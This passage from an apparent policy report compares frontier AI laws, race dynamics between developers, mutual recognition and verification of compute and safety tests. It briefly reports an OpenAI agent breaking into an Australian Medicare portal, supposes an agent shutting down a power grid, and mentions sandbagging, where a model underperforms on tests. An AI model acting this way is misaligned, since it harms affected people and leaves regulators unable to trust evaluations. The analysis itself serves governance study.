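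The plan also includes mandatory evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Officials could download these models, but to test a closed one they would need the developer's cooperation or some power over its Australian business. OpenAI has a team in the country and says it supports mandatory reporting, so it is relatively easy to regulate. A developer with no staff or customers in Australia could ignore the regulator.

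### Whether the host regulates training

The country that hosts the data centre has the most direct physical control. Its police can enter the building, and its courts can order the operator to cut off a customer. Few host countries use this power for AI safety. Even the EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained. An American company could train a model in Ireland, sell it only in the United States and avoid those duties, at least as long as nobody in the EU uses the model.

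Saudi Arabia wants to host much more of the world's computing power. It has no AI-specific law and has not announced a process for making one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Its data-protection and cybersecurity rules apply to AI, and its data and AI authority issues guidance on testing, ethics and risk, which CMS describes as non-binding unless another law gives it force. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists several newer policies, including a National AI Risk Management Framework. Neither source mentions a binding duty to test a frontier model before or after training it there.

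In April 2025, Saudi Arabia opened for comment a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law govern some data centres in the country, or clearly separated parts of them. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three versions of this arrangement.

| Type of hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies | Agreement between states |
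|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government's | Required |
| Extended | A foreign operator, for itself or its subscribers | The foreign country's | Required |
| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi-based provider | The customer's home country's | Not necessarily required |

In a virtual hub, a foreign country's courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* says this content includes software and data that the customer stores or processes in the hub. The definition seems broad enough to cover model weights. A customer could choose only the law of a country where it is domiciled or incorporated, so it could not pick the weakest law in the world unless it set up a subsidiary in that country and made the subsidiary the customer.

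CMS says that Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, and no adoption had become public by December 2026. CMS also points out that, despite its title, the draft regulates data hosting rather than AI models. If it became law, American law would apply to the content of an American company that trained a frontier model in a virtual hub. In January 2025, the United States revoked its federal reporting duty for large training runs, so no national rule in either country would specifically require a safety test.

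Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that such hubs would allow the EU AI Act to apply without a complex procedure. But a European customer might not face much stricter rules, because the Act would still apply mainly to models on the EU market unless the two governments agreed otherwise. A European company could train a model in Saudi Arabia for customers elsewhere and remain outside the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

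Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might be a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state". If OpenAI's agent had run in a virtual hub, its break-in at the Medicare portal might have met that test. But Saudi officials would have needed to learn of the break-in before they could act, and OpenAI itself took weeks to notice it. The government could also end a hub arrangement to protect national security, but the law would continue to apply for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data.

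The draft may have been intended as much to secure chips as to provide legal certainty. In May 2025, Computer Weekly reported that political analysts and industry insiders expected it to help Saudi Arabia obtain chips under American export controls, because it would give foreign computer systems there a status like an embassy's. The draft never became law, but the United States has since approved large chip sales to the Saudi company Humain, subject to security conditions.

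### Four kinds of gap

The fourth premise holds best for an online service whose developer wants customers in a large market. In other cases, it can fail because a state has no rule, because its rule doesn't reach the system, or because the state lacks the information or the enforcement body needed to apply it.

| Gap | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | B lets its data centre train an untested model | A safety law in B, or one in A that covers its companies abroad |
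| A rule without reach | The AI Act's duties do not apply to a model that its developer keeps off the EU market | A law in the developer's state, or an agreement with that state |
| A rule without information | Australia prohibited computer intrusion but did not learn of the Medicare break-in for 83 days | Monitoring by the developer and a deadline for reporting |
| A rule without an enforcer | The EU fines a company that has no staff, assets or customers in Europe | Help from the courts of a state where the company has assets |

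State C cannot close most of these gaps alone, because A controls the developer and B controls the data centre. A flow agreement could provide some of the help C needs without a common safety standard. A could promise to forward reports of incidents that affect C within two days of receiving them, and to collect fines that C's courts impose. But A's present law requires reports only of large training runs, so A might have nothing to forward after a break-in like the one in Australia.

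## How far national standards differ, and whether they pull one another down

A law that applies to a foreign developer may still require little of it. In December 2026, the EU could fine a company hundreds of millions of euros for failing to test a frontier model, while the UK had no law requiring a test. Some of these differences only create extra paperwork for companies, but others leave people unprotected. Governments may also weaken their rules to compete with each other, which would contradict the fifth premise of the case for agreement at the border.

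### Frontier rules in December 2026

The three American states with frontier laws use the same definition of a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines it as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

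| | Threshold | Testing | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Evaluation, including adversarial tests | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | None in the Act; the code often calls for outside evaluators | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
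| **US, federal law** | None | Voluntary review | None | None | None | No statute |
| **White House Accord** | None | Company's own controls | None | Yes, voluntary | None | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| **California** | 10²⁶ | Company's own published method | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York** | 10²⁶ | Company's own published method | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
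| **Illinois** | 10²⁶ | Company's own published method | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in danger | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| **China** | None; covers public services | Security assessment if a service can sway opinion | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | None | Suspension; fines under other laws | August 2023 |
| **South Korea** | 10²⁶, plus other criteria | Risk assessment | None fixed | None | 30 million won | January 2026 |
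| **Japan** | None | None | None | None | None | 2025 |
| **UK** | None | Voluntary | None | None | None | No statute |

These laws require different kinds of testing. EU providers must use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. California lets large developers choose their methods but requires them to publish those methods in a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. China's tests mostly concern what a public chatbot tells its users. A Chinese technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, such as subversion and discrimination, and for acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of them.

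The EU's deadlines in days come from its code of practice, which companies may sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health.

The fines differ most. A company with a yearly turnover of 20 billion dollars could owe about 600 million dollars in the EU but only 1 million for a first violation in California. South Korea's maximum fine is about 20,000 dollars, and its government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

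### The White House Accord

No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary government review before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee receives their findings and makes sure the problems get fixed. Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor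 or prescribe a single way to test.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Audits under Illinois law do not start until 2028, so the accord could bring outside audits a year earlier.

The Illinois audits will be harder to ignore. According to Carahsoft, developers there must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's attorney general, who can seek fines. The accord, by contrast, has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. A company that hires a lenient auditor breaks no law, although the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat false public claims about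 an audit as deceptive.

### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it online. That much computation is five times the EU's threshold but half the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It has to test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. If it has signed the code of practice, it must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release, according to the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

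The three American states don't count this as a frontier model. The company doesn't have to publish a risk assessment for it or report accidents it causes, though California's law encourages such reports. But California counts later training, so if the company spends more than another 5 × 10²⁵ operations improving the model, it becomes a frontier model and the duties apply.

South Korea's safety duties do not apply either, but the company must tell users they are dealing with generative AI. In China, the company must pass a security assessment if its service can sway public opinion, whatever the model's size. Japanese officials may ask the company for information and advise it. In the UK, the company can choose whether to invite the AI Security Institute to test the model. The White House Accord sets no threshold for computing operations, so a company that signed it would decide for itself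 whether this model is covered.

Models that fall below the American thresholds may also become more dangerous as training methods improve. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could match one that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ a year earlier, but California's law would cover only the older one.

More models will pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as companies buy more chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful exceed it now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

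### Paperwork, contradictions and gaps

Two different rules are fairly harmless if a company can obey both by following the stricter one. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that reports to all three states within 72 hours meets every deadline. It still has to fill in three forms and pay lawyers to compare the definitions, which is a heavier burden for a small company than for Google.

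The technology industry often points to the number of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most state AI laws don't concern frontier models, and the count doesn't show how many of them contradict each other.

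Two rules contradict each other when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect to do so. Even this conflict may have a technical solution, such as an outside service that confirms a user's age and then deletes the evidence.

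Companies can avoid many conflicts between national rules by offering different versions of a service, such as a chatbot that refuses political questions in China but answers them in France. This is harder with published weights, because everyone downloads the same file. For closed frontier models, the most likely conflict is that one government demands to examine a model while another orders the company to withhold it from foreigners.

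Companies have no reason to complain about a gap in protection. Suppose an agent running on the model in the example shuts down a regional power grid for two days without injuring anyone. In the EU, a company that signed the code must report the shutdown within two days of learning that the model was involved. In California, the law would not apply because the model is too small. Even with a larger model, the company would probably not have to report the shutdown unless it caused over a billion dollars in property damage.

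### How one state's rules affect another's

In downward competition, governments weaken their safety rules to attract companies or to avoid falling behind a rival. In relocation, a company moves to a state with laxer rules, which can happen without any government changing its law. A government may also be reluctant to regulate because it expects companies to leave. This reluctance is hard to measure because the result is that no law is passed.

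Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies around the world adopting EU standards even where no law requires it. She expects this when the market is too large to abandon, regulators can enforce their rules, customers cannot easily move away, and making one version for everybody is cheaper. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because companies that already follow them want their competitors to do the same.

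With AI, the last condition holds better for some rules than for others. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so the safety tests it runs for the EU are also informative about the model it sells in Brazil. Filters on the model's answers, however, are easy to change from country to country. The EU's rules on testing are therefore more likely to spread than its rules on content.

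### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models rivals who trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s is the first to build a transformative AI, which is safe with probability s. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

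Suppose A's developer leads B's by 0.2, both know this, and the enmity is 0.5. If A's developer chose a safety level of 0.6, B's developer could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4. B's developer would do so, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it let A's developer win. To stay ahead, A's developer therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4. B's developer would then expect just under 0.2 from winning and 0.2 from losing, so it stays behind. The finished AI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

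In general, the leader of two teams chooses a safety level s = L/e, up to a maximum of 1 (full safety), where L is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. The AI is therefore safer when the lead is larger or enmity is lower. Extra teams can increase the danger because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The danger falls if capability varies more between teams, because a larger lead lets the leader choose more safety.

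The paper's most surprising result is that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average chance of a disaster is 67 per cent if both teams know each other's capability and 50 per cent if neither knows even its own.

The paper does not include governments, but they are easy to add. Suppose each government values the outcome the same way its developer does, and A's government is considering a law requiring a safety level of at least 0.9.

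| Who passes the law | Who wins | Chance that the AI is safe | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A's developer | 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Only A | B's developer | About 70% | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Both | A's developer | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

If only state A passes the law, B's developer wins with a safety level just under 0.7. The AI is safer than it would be without the law, but A is slightly worse off, so A leaves its developer unregulated. If both states pass the law, it bars B's developer from cutting safety enough to catch up, and A's developer can choose full safety. Both governments then do better than with no law, although B would do best if only A passed it. The fifth premise fails in this example, because competition keeps A from adopting a rule it would otherwise want.

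The result depends on assumptions that may not describe real companies. In the model, only the first AI matters and every safety measure slows development. Real developers share a market with their rivals, and some safety work makes their products more reliable. The model fits best if governments believe that the first state to develop a much more powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage.

### Whether strict rules drive factories away

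Economists have studied relocation using data on polluting industries. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the 20 industries that regulation affected most, they estimate that it increased net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the total increase in trade.

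Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) examined how the Clean Air Act affected American multinationals' business abroad. The Act led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and foreign output by 9 per cent. The increase was not concentrated in developing countries, which suggests companies were not simply looking for the weakest rules.

These findings concern companies, but David Konisky studied governments in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), using records of how strictly American states enforced federal pollution laws from 1985 to 2000. A state's enforcement effort tended to follow that of the states it competed with for investment. In a pure race to the bottom, states would respond only when their competitors relaxed enforcement, but these states responded at other times too.

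The pollution studies probably overstate how much AI developers would gain by moving. A factory that leaves the United States no longer has to meet American emission limits, even if it still sells there. But a developer that moves to Mexico still has to follow Californian law if Californians can use its frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring.

### How port inspections raised shipping standards

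Shipowners can choose which state regulates their ships. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia, and Liberian law then governs the ship's safety. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's shipping tonnage. Some registries used to attract owners by requiring little of them, which left coastal states exposed to badly maintained ships.

Other states were able to respond through their ports. Under an agreement reached in Paris in 1982, European authorities inspect visiting ships and detain dangerous ones until the owner repairs them. The authorities also place each registry on a white, grey or black list. Ships from badly graded registries face more frequent inspections, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports, so using a lax registry can become expensive for shipowners.

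In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff estimated from 4,080 Swedish observations from 1996 to 2001 that inspectors found about 63 per cent fewer faults on a ship's next inspection. Part of this drop may be chance, because a ship inspected at its worst will usually look better the next time.

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), Elizabeth DeSombre found that many states that register ships raised their standards when ports and other groups shut out substandard ships, though not to the level of the strictest maritime countries.

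The EU could similarly examine online AI services from states with lax rules more often, but these checks would not keep out model weights that people download or cover models that developers use only internally.

### What governments have done about AI

In the United States, New York weakened its AI safety bill during negotiations but kept one rule stricter than California's. The legislature passed a stricter bill than California's in June 2025, but the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Lawmakers also cut the maximum fines from 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones to 1 million and 3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which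 is much shorter than California's.

Illinois adopted California's definitions in July 2026 but imposed stricter duties. It is the only one of the three states that requires yearly outside audits, and it protects whistleblowers more than California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A state that feared losing developers to its neighbours would be unlikely to do this, although developers that moved would still be subject to its law.

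Other state rules have failed or become weaker after the federal government opposed them. In February 2026, the White House called a frontier AI bill in Utah "unfixable", and the bill later died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a lighter one in May after xAI and the Justice Department sued, as Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. Such federal pressure can weaken rules even when states do not compete with each other.

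The federal pressure on state laws may ease in 2027. As first written, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to let states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her party will control both houses of Congress from January.

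The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI in areas such as recruitment and credit from August 2026 to December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the official reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Concern about European competitiveness was also part of the debate. But the EU did not postpone its rules for frontier models, and the Commission's power to fine their developers took effect on schedule.

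The best evidence that countries pull one another's standards down comes from the rivalry between the United States and China. Business Standard reports that Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China. His argument resembles the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*. But he might not regulate developers even if China fell far behind, because his administration has also opposed strict AI rules for other reasons.

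### What AI companies have done

Companies have sometimes withheld or delayed products in Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld models that can process images from the EU and complained of unpredictable regulation. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after they reached iPhones in the US. Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection and Apple's about competition law, so neither case shows that safety tests for frontier models drive companies away.

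Most leading Western developers accepted the EU's code of practice. The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and no major Chinese developer signed. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act by other means.

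These signatures are only weak evidence of a Brussels effect, which would require companies to apply the same standards to models they never sell in Europe. Outsiders know little about those models. The code and California's law both require a written safety framework, but that does not prove that California followed Europe. California's legislators noted that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

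Where companies build data centres seems to depend much more on electricity, land, taxes and access to chips than on AI safety rules. Governments therefore compete for data centres mainly with tax breaks and electricity. Virginia exempts large data centres from sales tax on their equipment, and in 2019 the state legislature's auditors estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies that used the exemption would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Around Dublin, the grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres for several years because it was short of power.

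Competition can also change what a company promises to do. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, the company dropped that commitment for when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly describes a race in which a team with a longer lead can take more precautions without falling behind.

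Anthropic made this change to a voluntary policy, and no government relaxed a law. California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them revise those frameworks, provided they publish any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Competition between developers can therefore lower the standard that California enforces without any change to the law.

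## Common minimum standards, mutual recognition and verification

Governments that fear a race between developers can agree on safety rules without giving up their own laws or threatening to withhold chips. Such an agreement can take four forms, which differ in how much each state has to change and how far it must trust the others.

Suppose States A, B and C want developers to test, before release, whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. Under identical standards, all three adopt the same rule, and none may demand more or less. Under a common minimum, each state must meet a shared standard but may exceed it. Under equivalence, one state accepts another's different rules in place of its own because it judges them good enough. Under mutual recognition, the states promise to accept each other's approvals, so a model approved in one can be sold in all three.

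| | A (reporting duty) | B (no safety law) | C (safety assessment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical standards** | Adds the test | Passes its first safety law | Adds the test and drops whatever goes further |
| **Common minimum** | Adds the test | Passes its first safety law | Adds the test and keeps the rest of its assessment |
| **Equivalence** | Needs a test that C finds good enough, or its developer goes through C's assessment | Needs the same if its companies want to sell in C | Studies the others' rules and can withdraw its approval |
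| **Mutual recognition** | Admits models that B or C approved | Admits models that A or C approved | Admits models that A or B approved, even if nobody tested them |

Mutual recognition is safe only if the three states have first agreed on a minimum standard. Equivalence and mutual recognition save developers from repeating tests, but they do not create a rule where none exists. C has nothing to recognise at present because neither A nor B requires a test. If the states promised mutual recognition now, A's developer could get approval in B and enter C's market without C's assessment.

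The European Union combines mutual recognition with common minimum standards. In 1979, its court ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol, because it was lawfully sold in France. For riskier products, such as toys and machinery, the member states adopted common safety requirements before they opened their markets to each other's goods.

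### What Europe missed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The United States and the EU have practised something close to mutual recognition in aviation since 2011. When Boeing designs an aircraft, the American regulator, the FAA, examines it in full. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then checks selected points, relies on the FAA for the rest and issues its own certificate. The two agencies swap roles for a European aircraft.

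Both authorities approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. False readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

EASA had relied on the FAA, and the FAA had left much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees. An international panel of aviation authorities found in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Both the American and European certificates depended on Boeing's account of MCAS, so the European one was not an independent second opinion on that system.

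After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, EASA reviewed the flight controls, ran its own test flights and refused to leave approval of the design changes to the FAA. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later. That was a short delay to accept for an independent check on an aircraft that had already been grounded for 20 months. Importing countries had also kept the power to act alone in an emergency, as China did when it grounded the aircraft two days before the United States.

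An AI regulator could easily build the same chain of trust. A state that accepted Californian oversight as equivalent, for example, would largely be accepting the developers' own tests. To avoid this, the state could repeat a few of the most important tests and keep the right to suspend a service immediately.

Repeating tests takes up more of a product's life for AI than for aircraft. An airliner flies for decades, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 12 weeks, so a ten-week review would have taken up most of that time. The reviewing state also needs access to the model, and the dispute over early access for British testers showed that another government can obstruct this.

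### Two data agreements that the EU court struck down

EU law lets companies send personal data freely to a foreign country if the European Commission finds that country's data protection adequate. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "adequate" to mean "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. Under this equivalence approach, the other country keeps its own law, and the Commission can withdraw its finding.

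In 2000, the European Commission approved Safe Harbour, an arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in 2015. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, the next year. The court struck that down in 2020 because American surveillance still went further than strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court.

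Companies had to stop using Privacy Shield immediately after the ruling. Many switched to standard contracts, but these did not solve the surveillance problem, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for transfers under such contracts. A third arrangement began that year. A lower EU court upheld it in 2025, and the challenger appealed. The arrangement rests partly on an American executive order, which a later president could revoke.

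The Commission had strong commercial reasons to find American data protection adequate, and an independent court twice decided that it had been too generous. Governments judging a major supplier's AI rules would face similar pressure. A court that hears private complaints makes a lenient finding harder to sustain, but it can also end an arrangement immediately. Hospitals that relied on a model their government had admitted based on foreign tests would then need time to replace it.

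In both cases, the recognising authority learned of its mistake from outside the procedure, through crashes in one and a leak in the other. A state that recognises foreign AI tests should expect to learn of mistakes in the same way, so it would do well to require prompt accident reports and protect whistleblowers.

### When a minimum becomes a ceiling

A common minimum may hold back states that want to do more. Companies can argue that the international standard is enough, and governments have to justify stricter rules under trade law. If every state must consent to the minimum, it may also be only as high as the least willing state wants.

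How much this matters depends on how the harm spreads. In the earlier example, three states score 9, 8 and 2 for care. Suppose they agree on a minimum of 5.

| | Scores | Protection if the least careful state decides it | Protection if contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 9, 8, 2 | 2 | 19 |
| Minimum, and the careful states stay strict | 9, 8, 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Minimum that becomes a ceiling | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 15 |

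The case for a common minimum standard is much stronger for a few severe dangers than for AI in general. When one careless state can expose everyone, for example by failing to secure the weights of a dangerous model, a minimum helps even if more careful states lower their standards to match it. Protection against other harms, such as voice-cloning fraud, depends on the combined efforts of all states. If states do no more than the minimum to prevent those harms, everyone is worse off than with no agreement.

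Bank regulation suggests that states sometimes go beyond an agreed minimum. In 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. After the financial crisis, a new version raised this to 10.5 per cent, including a safety buffer, and Switzerland raised it to 19 per cent for its two largest banks. Switzerland had an unusual reason to be strict, because those banks were very large compared with its economy. One of them, Credit Suisse, collapsed in 2023 even though it met its capital requirements.

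An agreement can protect states with stricter rules by giving them an explicit right to exceed the minimum. It can also set a date for raising the minimum, which an AI agreement would need anyway because training methods change quickly.

### How good the checks have to be

A party to a common minimum standard would want to know whether the others were complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. Without it, states may miss deals that would benefit all of them, as in the earlier example where neither A nor B adopts a rule alone.

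In that example, each state gains 2 a year if both follow the rule. A state that secretly drops it gains 3. Suppose B considers cheating for one year, and A will drop the rule for good if it finds out. If the agreement would otherwise last five more years, B gains 1 by cheating and risks losing 10. Any chance of detection above one in ten should deter B. If the agreement had only one year left, the chance would have to be over one in two. So imperfect checks can support a long agreement, but not if one undetected breach is enough to cause a disaster.

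To check that B is following the pathogen rule, A can read B's law, but it would also need to know whether B's regulator has enough staff to apply the law and whether anyone is training models without the regulator's knowledge. For each declared model, A would want evidence that the developer tested the version it later released, that the test was sound, and that B acted on any bad result.

### What chip counts and records can establish

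States can learn something about each other's computing power without permission. Satellites can spot construction and power lines, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. These methods work best on huge sites. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, no more than a large supermarket might use. Observers also cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

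Inspectors inside a declared data centre can count chips and compare serial numbers with sales records, but they cannot count chips that the owner has hidden elsewhere. The MIRI treaty would leave only clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. That is two standard servers, so inspectors would have to be confident that nobody had hidden a cluster of three servers. Harack and colleagues would also check small data centres, because developers may spread training over many of them.

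Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. According to Ansari, governments could use these records today, but the records do not cover data centres whose owners use their own chips, and no provider sees what a customer rents elsewhere. The EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

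Software can help to sort the records. In one set of tests, classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If a data centre ran 1,000 jobs, 50 of them AI training, and the software erred on 5 per cent of each kind, it would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others. About half of the inspectors' investigations would therefore be false alarms. An operator who disguised its training might evade detection much more often, and Ansari found no systematic tests of this.

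A more ambitious idea is to have each chip count its own calculations. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks spread over the chip each track an allowance that runs down as the chip works. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything entering and leaving it. The cheapest option is to adapt counters already in H100s, but engineers built these to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

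None of these designs is ready for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough chips have the feature. If chip companies started in January 2027, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, and some makers could leave the meters out, so Ansari sees a limited window for such measures. He would also settle for chips that reveal tampering, since no chip can withstand every attack by a determined government.

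Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres, where they expect that a few years of serious effort could make rules on AI development and use verifiable. They propose installing special checking hardware there, which might avoid the wait for a new generation of chips. The ratings in their report differ sharply between types of agreement.

| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
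|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and answering AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

States can already check much of what they promise each other about chips, but promises about how developers train and test models still depend largely on trust. In the short term, this favours agreements on the flow of chips.

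### Why a safety test is harder to check

Suppose State B's records are perfect and show that a developer used 20,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 per cent of their peak, or about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. They would show that the model exceeds the EU's compute threshold, but not whether it is dangerous.

A ban on large training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would need no common standard beyond a compute threshold. Verification would involve tracking chips and checking how their owners use them, without having to judge any safety test. A duty to test models is less restrictive but much harder to verify.

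A model may pass a test only because the testers do not know how to draw out its abilities or because the developer trained it on the questions. The unsolved problems of evaluation that Harack and colleagues list include sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can, and dangers that arise only when someone combines several models. An outside tester with full access to the model can reduce some of these problems, but a good result still means only that this tester found nothing.

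Secrecy is another difficulty, because the developer does not want to give its weights to a foreign government and the government does not want to publish its questions about pathogens. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and neither controls alone. The developer would load the model, the government would load the test, and only the score would be released. Both could then trust that this model had taken this test, but they would still need experts to judge whether the test was good.

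### What the United States and China have agreed

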